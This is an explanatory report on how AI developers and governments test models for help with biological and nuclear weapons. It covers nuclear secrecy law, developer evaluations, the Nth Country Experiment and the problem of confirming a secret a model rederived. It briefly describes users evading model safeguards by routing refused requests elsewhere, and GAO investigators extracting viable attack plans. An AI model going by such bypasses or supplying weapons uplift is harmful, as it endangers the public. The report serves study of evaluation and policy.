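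Public information is not always better than secret information, either. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, a journal article, documents a trail of "gross and gratuitous misinformation" about the cult. Its main criticism is that people drew the wrong lesson from a group that spent a good deal of time and money and failed completely. An assessor who relied on that misinformation would have started by assuming a threat actor far more capable than the cult was.

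### What developers can see

Developers now have their own source of information about the people who interest intelligence agencies, because some of those people use their models. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that it found concerning. As far as the company knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Anthropic saw | What left the intent unclear |
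|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for work on making the virus spread better and evade immunity, at a military institute | The same work could help with vaccines and treatments |
| Avian influenza | Weeks of planning by a user who hid their location and whose group probably had virus samples | The work could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain early |
| Orthopoxviruses (the smallpox family) | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour through a reseller | The proposed experiment weakened the virus |
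| Venom molecules | A state-supported project whose data covered paralysis as well as pain relief | The stated aim was new medicines |
| Redesigned toxins | A user who asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports | The user described most of the work as medical |

These records show a lot about what the scientists were doing but very little about why. Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* goes well beyond what Anthropic asserted. In the article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the situation "incredibly nuanced".

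Getting round Anthropic's block also has an innocent explanation, because the scientists worked in places where Anthropic does not offer its models and anyone there had to do the same to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An affiliation with such an institution is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme. If the researchers are like most of Biopreparat's staff, they may not know the purpose of their work, in which case nothing they type would reveal it.

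The report is more informative when the purpose is obvious. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. After what seems to have been a failed test firing, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic could see where the group was stuck almost as soon as the group knew it, whereas outsiders could learn this about Aum Shinrikyo only once its members were in prison. But Anthropic saw only the software work and says its view of the wider programme was limited.

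Intent is also easier to judge in cyberattacks, because breaking into a ministry's email is hostile whatever the reason. Identifying the attacker is harder. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model to carry out attacks largely by itself, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, it had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, work this way, and it warned that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Anthropic pointed to a Russian state link in another campaign, against Ukrainian and European governments, partly because the evidence agreed with what others had published about a known group.

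Agencies themselves may be learning from developers. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026), testifying as director of national intelligence, gave the Senate one example of AI in cyber operations, an August 2025 extortion campaign against government, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case that Anthropic made public that month.

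Developers also miss a lot, because they see only their own users and sometimes can't see even those. The platform behind the chikungunya case reached Claude through a service that kept no record of the content, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. Nobody can monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

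Anthropic chose which cases to publish and left out the details that would let anyone check them. It may have good reasons, including the safety of the scientists. But an outside assessor has to trust the company's reading of its logs, much as a policymaker without access to the underlying reports had to trust the intelligence estimate on Iraq.

### What agencies publish

Intelligence agencies publish some of their conclusions. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment that China, North Korea and Russia probably maintain the ability to produce and use traditional biological agents. Most states with chemical or biological programmes developed the weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings, although some have recently pursued or expanded large-scale capabilities. The agencies think a terrorist attack within the United States would most likely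 come from a lone offender inspired by foreign groups, and they attribute much of the plotting in 2025 to teenagers.

An assessor without a clearance could use this to describe two reasonable threat actors: a government scientist with a good laboratory and a lone amateur with very little. That is enough to begin the first step but helps much less with the second, because the agencies do not say what any of these people have tried or where they are stuck.

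The omissions are hard to interpret. The section on terrorism does not mention chemical or biological weapons. That could mean that no group is seriously pursuing them, or that the agencies know of one and don't want to reveal it. The National Interest (2026) generally approved of the document but criticized it for hedging on specific ongoing cyber operations. The agencies offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

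The agencies give AI more prominence than in earlier years, but as Defense One (2026) observed, they treat it more as a force that shapes every other threat than as a separate threat. They write that AI could help design weapons, but they name no one in their section on AI who has tried to use a model to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

The classified version may contain such names, which would give an assessor good reason to ask for it. But the agencies publicly admit that technologies with both civilian and military uses make weapons programmes harder to detect. Biology has many such technologies, so even an assessor with every clearance might find that the agencies are partly guessing too.

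## Testing a model for help with nuclear weapons

Once assessors have chosen a threat actor, they have to write test tasks and decide which answers are right. The claim that this requires classified knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons. American law keeps most people from learning the right answers about weapons design, and it may also bar someone who works them out alone from writing them down.

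### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data. As Quist recounts, it covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium in a weapon or reactor), and using that material to generate power. A December 1945 draft in Congress would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators struggled to separate the two, and the final Act controlled nearly everything. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it, explicitly added weapon design to the definition. It also let officials move information into a second category, later called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

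Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data is secret as soon as someone works it out, without any official's decision, which is why specialists call it "born classified". Officials can only release it or, since 1954, move it to another category. A private person or company can create Restricted Data, because the government doesn't have to own the information. Anyone who wants access to it needs a clearance.

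This makes nuclear tests very different from biological ones for an AI company, whose staff can write biology questions freely from published papers. If the staff worked out a fact about weapons design that is still secret, in order to mark a model's answer, their answer key would be Restricted Data on a plain reading of the law. They would be holding it without a clearance, so a careful company has good reason not to try.

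Around 1940, before the first Act, American scientists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German effort might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. The Germans were capable physicists with their own laboratories, and they still didn't notice their mistake. A grader without a clearance could make the same kind of mistake when marking an answer that depends on a secret value.

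### What OpenAI could test without secrets

OpenAI was unusually candid about the limits of such tests in its December 2024 system card for o1, the document describing how it tested the model. It reported that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon.

OpenAI ran three tests. In one, nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics held open-ended conversations with a version of o1 that the company had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team had found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. They studied OpenAI's four risk levels, took a 20-question quiz on them and judged whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Of the 42 conversations, 32 received a final rating of Low and 10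 received Medium. Four had first received High, but other experts reviewed those ratings and lowered them.

The other two tests used written questions. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to stopping the spread of weapons. The other tested expert and tacit knowledge about creating radiological and nuclear threats, using unclassified but potentially sensitive information. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the questions for both. OpenAI reported that the finished o1 scored 70% on one of these sets, about level with its preview version and well above the older GPT-4o.

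A score of 70% suggests that o1 could answer many of the questions a nuclear engineer would think worth asking. It doesn't show how much a person would gain from using the model, or whether the model could go beyond the published literature. The conversations are better evidence on both points, but the experts disagreed about the four that mattered most. Someone with access to weapons data might have settled those disagreements, and might have sided with the first rater. Some of the nine may have known classified facts from earlier jobs, but they could not have used them openly in a test that excluded classified information.

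OpenAI concluded from the unclassified evidence that the finished model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help to cover both weapons development and securing nuclear and radiological material.

How far an outsider can get depends on the part of the work:

| Part of the work | What an assessor without a clearance can check | Where the check stops |
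|---|---|---|
| General nuclear science | Answers, against textbooks and published papers | Hardly anywhere |
| Stealing and moving material | Plans, with help from security specialists | Unpublished security arrangements at real sites |
| Producing material | Answers about declassified methods | Details that are still Restricted Data |
| Designing a weapon | Whether an answer agrees with public sources | Whether an answer is right where public sources are silent or wrong |

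### What developers report now

Anthropic's main safety reports from 2026 contain little about nuclear weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests, but the only weapons they cover are chemical and biological. The *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers four priority dangers: sabotage by AI systems, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones.

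The company chose these partly by combining the possible damage with its likelihood. It also looked for a clear role for AI in creating the danger, and gave less priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI seemed likely to change that. Nuclear terrorism would probably get low priority under the last criterion, because no group outside a government has ever set off a nuclear weapon.

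Anthropic does cover radiological and nuclear threats in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a California law. NNSA has also tested Claude models, and Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that this work was continuing. Readers of Claude's system cards therefore probably can't see the most important nuclear tests of the models.

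OpenAI and Google each put nuclear risk in a single category with chemical, biological and radiological risk. OpenAI does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, and Google does it in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and its later *Frontier Safety Framework*. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company turned on stronger safeguards for an earlier model because of that model's abilities in biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records that Google DeepMind's tests have covered nuclear and radiological abilities. Still, a single verdict on all four risks could rest on a lot of biology testing and very little nuclear testing.

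Developers may also have good reasons to publish little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is working on shared nuclear evaluations, but according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it will release material only after expert review, because publications about creating nuclear threats could themselves be dangerous. In a research update, the Forum also called it "inherently difficult to determine" whether the most advanced AI could substantially increase nuclear risks. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is testing, but it prevents outsiders from judging the quality of any tests.

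### A private contractor

Amazon has published more than most companies about who tests its models for nuclear risks. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) names Nemesys Insights as the company's contractor for radiological and nuclear risks, alongside Deloitte for biology and a research group at Carnegie Mellon University for chemistry.

Nemesys started with red teaming on how a group without state backing might get or use illicit material. The two scenarios involved a violent group acquiring and using a radioactive source, and a group acquiring highly enriched uranium and moving it across borders. The exercise was small, with eight operational and technical specialists working in two teams to write and refine plans over a six-hour cycle. Nemesys then evaluated the model's responses to prompts and ran uplift studies. Amazon reported the design but no separate nuclear score.

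The uranium scenario ended with transport. The nuclear part of the later study by Gupta and colleagues, which also involved Nemesys, ended before a weapon was produced too. A contractor can do useful work without Restricted Data by choosing scenarios like these, but they don't test weapons design.

This work can affect whether Amazon releases a model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, combined automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies to decide whether that model exceeded the company's release thresholds. But the automated weapons tests charted in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) are all biological or chemical, so the nuclear assessment has to rely on human studies, which are much slower to repeat for a new model.

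### The argument from material

Leaving out weapons design may not matter much. The basic science is more than eighty years old. Scientists discovered fission in the winter of 1938–39, and within months many physicists realised that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. Attempts to hold back publication in 1939 failed. Today, a would-be nuclear terrorist mainly lacks the uranium or plutonium.

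Lackner and Kara (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group without a state behind it, but that such a group might manage a crude device using public information. The main obstacle is then getting the nuclear material, most of which is in heavily guarded facilities. The first question about a model is therefore whether it would help someone defeat the security at those facilities. Assessors can study that without discussing how a weapon works.

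The paper grew out of two meetings in 2025 between AI developers and nuclear security experts. Participants expected models to help most with choosing a target and planning an attack, by pulling together public information that is too scattered and technical for most people to use. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search large amounts of data. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still have to get in physically. The European Leadership Network judged in 2024 that language models were more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear ones.

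The Frontier Model Forum funded the meetings, and its members are AI companies that would benefit if they could do most of the assessment without secrets. But the point about material is much older than the current AI industry. Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, has also seen the problem from the side of those guarding the material.

The argument is easier to examine with numbers, which are invented here.

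chance of a weapon = chance of getting the material × chance of a working device once the group has it

Suppose a group has a 0.1% chance of getting fissile material and, if it does, a 20% chance of building a device that works. Its overall chance is 0.02%. A model that solved every design problem would raise this only to 0.1%. A model that raised the chance of getting the material to 10%, and gave no help with design, would raise the overall chance to 2%. An assessor with limited time should start by testing whether the model helps with getting the material.

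But if the group already has the material, the same perfect design help raises its chance from 20% to 100%. That is an uplift of 80 percentage points, a thousand times as much as in the previous case.

### Actors who already have material

Design help therefore matters only to states with their own material and to groups that have stolen some. Assessors who test only for help with theft will miss both.

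The argument is also weaker for states because they may be able to make their own fissionable material, whereas the terrorists Lackner and Kara have in mind would need to steal it. The definition of Restricted Data covers the production of this material as well as weapons design. The graphite measurement that American scientists withheld was a secret about production, since it concerned reactors and not bombs. So the main obstacle for a state starting from nothing may be partly secret, and an assessor without a clearance could have trouble judging whether a model helps overcome it.

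On the other hand, a government that can produce its own fissile material can probably find physicists at least as good as the young ones in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, who got a long way with weapons design using public sources. If its chance of building a working device without help is already 90%, even perfect help adds only 10 percentage points. A model might still save the programme years of work or several failed attempts, but a measure that counts only eventual success would not reflect this.

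Whether an assessor needs design secrets thus depends a good deal on the threat actor. Amazon's policy covers non-experts, and Google DeepMind's covers actors with low to medium resources. The argument from material is strong for such actors, so a developer following its own policy can reasonably concentrate on theft. A government worried about a hostile state's weapons programme can't limit its focus in this way, which is one reason for the Energy Department to lead the American government's nuclear tests.

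Plant operators and regulators, rather than weapons designers, hold the secrets relevant to stealing nuclear material. The experts whom Lackner and Kara consulted worried that a model might fill in the redacted parts of public documents about a nuclear site. Checking the model's guesses requires the unredacted documents. Operators and regulators can do this for the facilities they run or oversee, so an assessor may get more help from them than from a weapons laboratory.

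A developer can also avoid part of the problem by blocking all requests about weapons design. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for such help, so refusing does little harm. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the developer should therefore block these requests even if the probability of danger is low, and a classified test would rarely change that decision. The test could still help the developer decide which requests to block, because reactors and weapons depend on the same physics and a crude filter would hinder ordinary nuclear engineers. A classified test of design ability would be much more useful for models that people can download and run themselves, because blocking doesn't work for those.

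### Radiological devices

A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but it is much simpler, and far less of the information about it is secret. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day. The definition of Restricted Data covers atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power, so most knowledge about these sources falls outside it.

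Private assessors have therefore gone further with radiological weapons than with nuclear ones. Amazon's exercise followed the radioactive source through to its use but the uranium only as far as transport, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material effect only for radiological weapons. Outside specialists found a real danger without any weapons secrets, but this is weak evidence about whether they could have found one in nuclear weapons design.

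Intelligence about who is looking for radioactive sources, or unpublished details of how sites protect them, could still change an assessment. Judging the risk of sabotage at a nuclear power plant also requires detailed knowledge, which belongs mostly to the people who run and regulate the plants. Such sabotage could release far more radiation than a small device, and Lackner and Kara give it as much attention as theft.

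Developers often test radiological and nuclear threats together, which makes their results hard to interpret. OpenAI's 42 conversations with o1 covered both, and the company published one set of ratings for all of them. An outside expert can fairly reliably rate a plan for a radiological device Low. The same rating for help with nuclear weapons design is much less certain, because the expert may not know the right answer. If developers published the two sets of ratings separately, readers could see how much of the verdict depended on questions that people without a clearance can answer.

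## Judging whether a model has worked out a secret from public sources

A model trained only on public text can still produce a secret by putting the right facts together. Working out a secret independently from public sources is called rederivation, and people did it long before language models existed. If outsiders can rederive a nuclear secret, they may also be able to tell when a model has done so, and a company would then have less need for a weapons laboratory to grade its tests. But the law may treat what outsiders work out as secret, and people who know the right answer may not be free to confirm it.

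### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried that an unknown number of other countries might follow. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, decided to find out how hard it would be for a government with no access to secrets to design a nuclear weapon. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute unconnected with the NSA, published declassified records of it.

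Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked them for their ignorance of nuclear physics. They had to design a weapon powerful enough that a few would give a small country real influence abroad.

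The physicists could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but they could not consult classified information. The committee supervising them communicated with them only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's "raised eyebrows" would reveal when they were close to the right answer.

The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and could have finished much sooner with the easier one. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about speed.

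The physicists thought their design was credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb design without one. They learned what the experts thought only after their last briefing at the laboratory. According to Dobson, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

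Dobson told journalists this decades later. A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable, but much of the official report is still secret, including its main conclusions, the bibliography, most of the design and an account of possible security leaks that the physicists had noticed. The only facts the laboratory treated as unclassified were that the physicists had used public sources and that they had succeeded. The physicists needed security clearances because any design information they produced would be Restricted Data from the start.

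This is somewhat encouraging for assessing models without access to secrets. Capable newcomers reached a working design and correctly judged that it would work before anyone told them. However, they were a single team, and Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody repeated the experiment to see how often a team would be confident and wrong, as the German physicists were about graphite. Weapons experts with full access to the secrets were still needed to confirm that the design was good.

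### A student and a magazine

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, set out to design an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection, and argued that if he could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could. According to Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, he used textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to companies. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him on the condition that Dyson would not supply classified information.

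Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. He was frightened by how quickly and easily Phillips had collected the information, which is a judgment more about the search than about the bomb. There is no public verdict on the design from a weapons laboratory to compare with Frank's. The case is therefore good evidence that the information was easy to find, but much weaker evidence that a student could put it together properly. The public can't settle the question by reading the paper, because the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton analysis of how nuclear secrecy law might apply to AI.

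Three years later Howard Morland wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, using public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the science was public, but argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government could suppress a secret that someone had pieced together from public facts.

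Morland evidently got close enough to a real secret to alarm the government, but his magazine article described a concept, which is much less than the engineering design that Livermore's physicists produced. His method was also less controlled, because he talked to people in the field, and one of them may have given him the kind of hint that Livermore's rule on written messages was meant to prevent. By suing, the government also showed readers that it thought Morland had got something right.

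### From a paper design to a weapon

Making a weapon takes more than a credible design on paper. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They wrote that if designers stopped work and trained nobody to replace them, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the documents.

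According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Frank made much the same point when he introduced the Livermore results to officials. He thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding is much harder to pass on. The physicists had also assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a reactor. An appendix to their report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million at the prices of the time and need several hundred staff. Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the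 Proliferation of WMD*, adds chemists, materials specialists and institutions that can manage large construction projects. A model that produced a perfect design would supply only part of what a country needs to build a weapon.

However, the Livermore design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build the device. Selden, who made a career in weapons development, thought decades later that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Tacit knowledge also matters less when the secret is a single measured value, like the graphite result.

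If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a model that rederives a design is less dangerous than it looks, but judging the design is no easier and may be harder. In the laboratories, senior colleagues review what a designer proposes, and their ability to tell a good design from a merely plausible one is probably tacit too. A good physicist with every relevant document could still misjudge a model's answer because they lack that experience.

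### The marking problem

The marking problem is that telling a tester without a clearance that a model's answer is correct discloses the secret, wherever the model got the answer. For example, a tester who has a model's answer about weapons design has only a plausible guess until an expert at a weapons laboratory confirms it.

An expert who tells a tester that a model's answer is wrong usually discloses much less than one who confirms that it is right. If the model gives eight different answers when the tester repeats the question, and one of them is right, a "no" to one answer still leaves seven candidates, while a "yes" identifies the right one. But saying "no" to seven of the eight identifies the last one as surely as a "yes" would.

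Language models make the problem worse because each extra guess costs very little. Imagine a weak model that has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each independent try:

chance of at least one right answer in 300 tries = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If an expert marks every answer a weak model gives, the model becomes a fairly reliable way to get the secret, because the marks identify the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones that the user could not otherwise tell apart from it.

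An attacker has the same difficulty. Someone who gets a design from a model and cannot check it has to risk a lot of work, and perhaps scarce material, on an answer that may be wrong. A leaked official document is more useful to them than the same facts from a chatbot. An expert who knows that the model's answer is right could therefore overestimate how much it would help a user who doesn't know. The expert's overestimate would be smaller if the user were a state that could run its own experiments.

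American officials have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because secrets sometimes turn up in books and on websites. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that such material is secret, or confirm or expand on its technical accuracy. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, officials consider declassifying the information.

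The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment under this "no comment" policy as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the secret, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Staff may collect public documents about nuclear weapons, but they may not compile only those that contain secrets or note in the margins which passages are right. Anyone who deliberately confirms a secret risks penalties that can include prosecution.

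The department wrote the policy for published material, and a model's private answer to a tester may not count as published. That probably makes little practical difference, because an expert who confirmed the answer would still be giving a secret to someone without a clearance.

An expert who marks eight answers out of ten and declines to comment on the other two reveals which two involve secrets. The bulletin warns staff about this and suggests replying "We do not comment on this type of information" to all questions on a subject. But a tester who gets that reply also learns nothing about the harmless answers.

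Staff who discuss a classified subject as part of their job may comment on facts they know are unclassified. An agency could therefore grade a test consisting only of such facts, but the results wouldn't show whether the model had worked out a secret. The agency could also grade the secret answers itself and give the company only a general verdict, but the company would then have to trust the grading.

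### Public facts that are secret together

Every publication that Livermore's physicists consulted was open or unclassified, yet the Energy Department still withholds the bibliography. The list would show which publications are useful to someone designing a bomb, and most readers could not work that out from a library catalogue.

For nuclear information, the regulation describes two ways unclassified facts can become secret together. In classification by association, two or more facts make a secret statement when combined in a specific way. In classification by compilation, a large number of items becomes sensitive because of how they were selected or arranged, or because the set is so complete.

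A model's answer is more likely to be a case of association, because it may connect two facts that no publication had connected. Compilation is more of a risk for the company's test, since a few hundred nuclear engineering questions with correct answers might together show what a weapons designer needs to know. Officials use classification guides to decide such cases and share them only with people who have a need to know, so a company can't look up in advance which combinations to avoid.

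A company can get some help from the regulation's general presumptions. Officials normally treat basic science, civilian reactors and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material as unclassified, but not the technology for enriching uranium. They normally treat detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material as secret. A company could write questions about the normally unclassified topics with reasonable confidence.

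The company's answer key is a harder case if it contains a secret that the staff worked out. The regulation presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until an official decides. But only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that private people generate without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce publicly that it has made such a decision. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department adopted this rule in 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

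Officials have rarely used the power. In 2001 the department classified SILEX, a privately developed way of enriching uranium, and the owners did not object. Secrecy News first called this the only such case, then issued a correction because a current and a former classification official each remembered another. One involved a different laser method of separating isotopes, and the other was laser fusion technology that a private company developed in the early 1970s.

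Those cases concerned new inventions. According to Secrecy News, disputes like Morland's concern facts that the government had already classified. A model that rederives a secret has produced the same kind of fact as Morland did, so a company might not be able to rely on the rule that only the secretary or deputy can classify private work, and a cautious company would probably assume that it can't. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must also get the department to review it first, so a thorough public report on a model's knowledge of weapons design would need that review in any case.

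Widespread use of AI models could eventually weaken the case for keeping some of these secrets. Before officials classify new nuclear information, they must consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the classification system look less credible. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they can't classify it. Under those rules, it would be hard to justify secrecy for a fact that every chatbot gives out, though declassifying it would confirm that the chatbots' answer is correct.

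The rules may also change. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (May 2026) listed them among regulations that could lawfully be given a conditional expiry date. The Act would remain in force if the rules lapsed.

### How the Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model

According to Zhang and Henderson, a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions entirely from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate or receive such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, which might allow the government to block a model before its release.

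How a developer releases a model could matter a great deal. If anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and extract a secret from them, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be "born secret". If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. Developers of downloadable models would then have the most to fear from the Act, because they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

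Developers might find it hard to argue that they had no reason to expect harm. As Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren assumed that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article could cause it. They suggest that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had warned publicly about nuclear risks from its own models. If so, the law would discourage developers from testing carefully and publishing worrying results, because those results would be evidence against them.

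This prediction about what courts would do depends heavily on a 1979 preliminary injunction that binds no other court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give reasons to doubt that the government would win easily. The constitutional right to free speech probably covers text that people produce with language models, and courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Working bomb instructions might meet that standard, but general physics would not, and much of what a model writes about nuclear weapons falls in between.

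Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and explain to developers how to test for nuclear secrets. Private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a process they can find and follow. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting information still makes sense if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest paying more attention to later stages, which for nuclear weapons would presumably include protecting nuclear material.

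### Tests of models so far

There is some direct evidence that models can work out things nobody has told them. In 2024 Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers produced by a hidden rule, such as adding 14. The model could then write the rule as computer code and apply it in reverse, without spelling out its reasoning. The researchers pointed out that removing dangerous facts from training data might not be enough if a model can infer them from what remains. Inferring a rule like this is much easier than designing a weapon, but GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than current models.

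A test by the Law Reform Institute comes closer to real secrets. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the institute questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. The institute worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items fall under the arms export rules. Every model produced, in at least one category, information that would probably count as controlled "technical data", which means information needed to design, produce or operate military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards.

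Export-controlled information differs from classified information. An American engineer can often handle controlled data without a security clearance, but needs permission to send it to most foreigners. The expert could therefore judge from an answer's subject and level of detail whether it was probably controlled, without a secret answer key. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and the institute described the test as a proof of concept. It did not publish the categories, to avoid helping people evade the rules.

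The export rules exempt information in the public domain, such as the contents of books on sale. According to the same article, an answer a model assembles from scattered sources may not be exempt, because the combination may never have appeared in print. The government made a very similar argument against *The Progressive*. The institute did not report whether any answer matched a single existing document, so its test is good evidence that models give out controlled information but weaker evidence that they worked it out themselves.

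These rules also restrict the testers. Lawfare points out that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help someone weaponize a biological agent can raise export-control problems. An American company with foreign staff might therefore need legal advice before its team discusses the results, even if none of them are classified.

*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) describes an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans despite the safeguards. This is strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, but a plan can be detailed and viable without containing anything secret.

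Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model rederived a secret about nuclear weapons design. This is weak evidence that models can't do it, because a tester might need a clearance to recognise the secret and would then be barred from publishing it. Livermore's result gives reason to expect that a strong model could rederive the design of at least a simple fission weapon. The physicists needed only three person-years and the open literature of the 1960s, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once on everything published since.

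## Testing a model for help with biological weapons

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a virologist who works out something dangerous about a virus does not create a government secret by writing it down. If an AI company's staff disagree about the answer to a test question, they can often settle it by experimenting on a harmless relative of the organism.

However, some biological knowledge is secret, and people who want security agencies to run these tests argue that the secret knowledge matters most.

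### A policy of leaving research open

The main American policy on restricting research results is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985 after a dispute over how much the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. It says the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Officials can't order a university scientist to keep unclassified results quiet unless a law lets them. In November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that the policy still applied.

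The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. This definition excludes industrial development and production, where companies have their own reasons for secrecy. A vaccine manufacturer's knowledge of how to grow microbes in bulk might be useful to a weapons programme, but it is a trade secret that the government may never have seen. A retired production engineer would therefore be more useful to an assessor seeking this knowledge than a security clearance would.

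| Kind of knowledge | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
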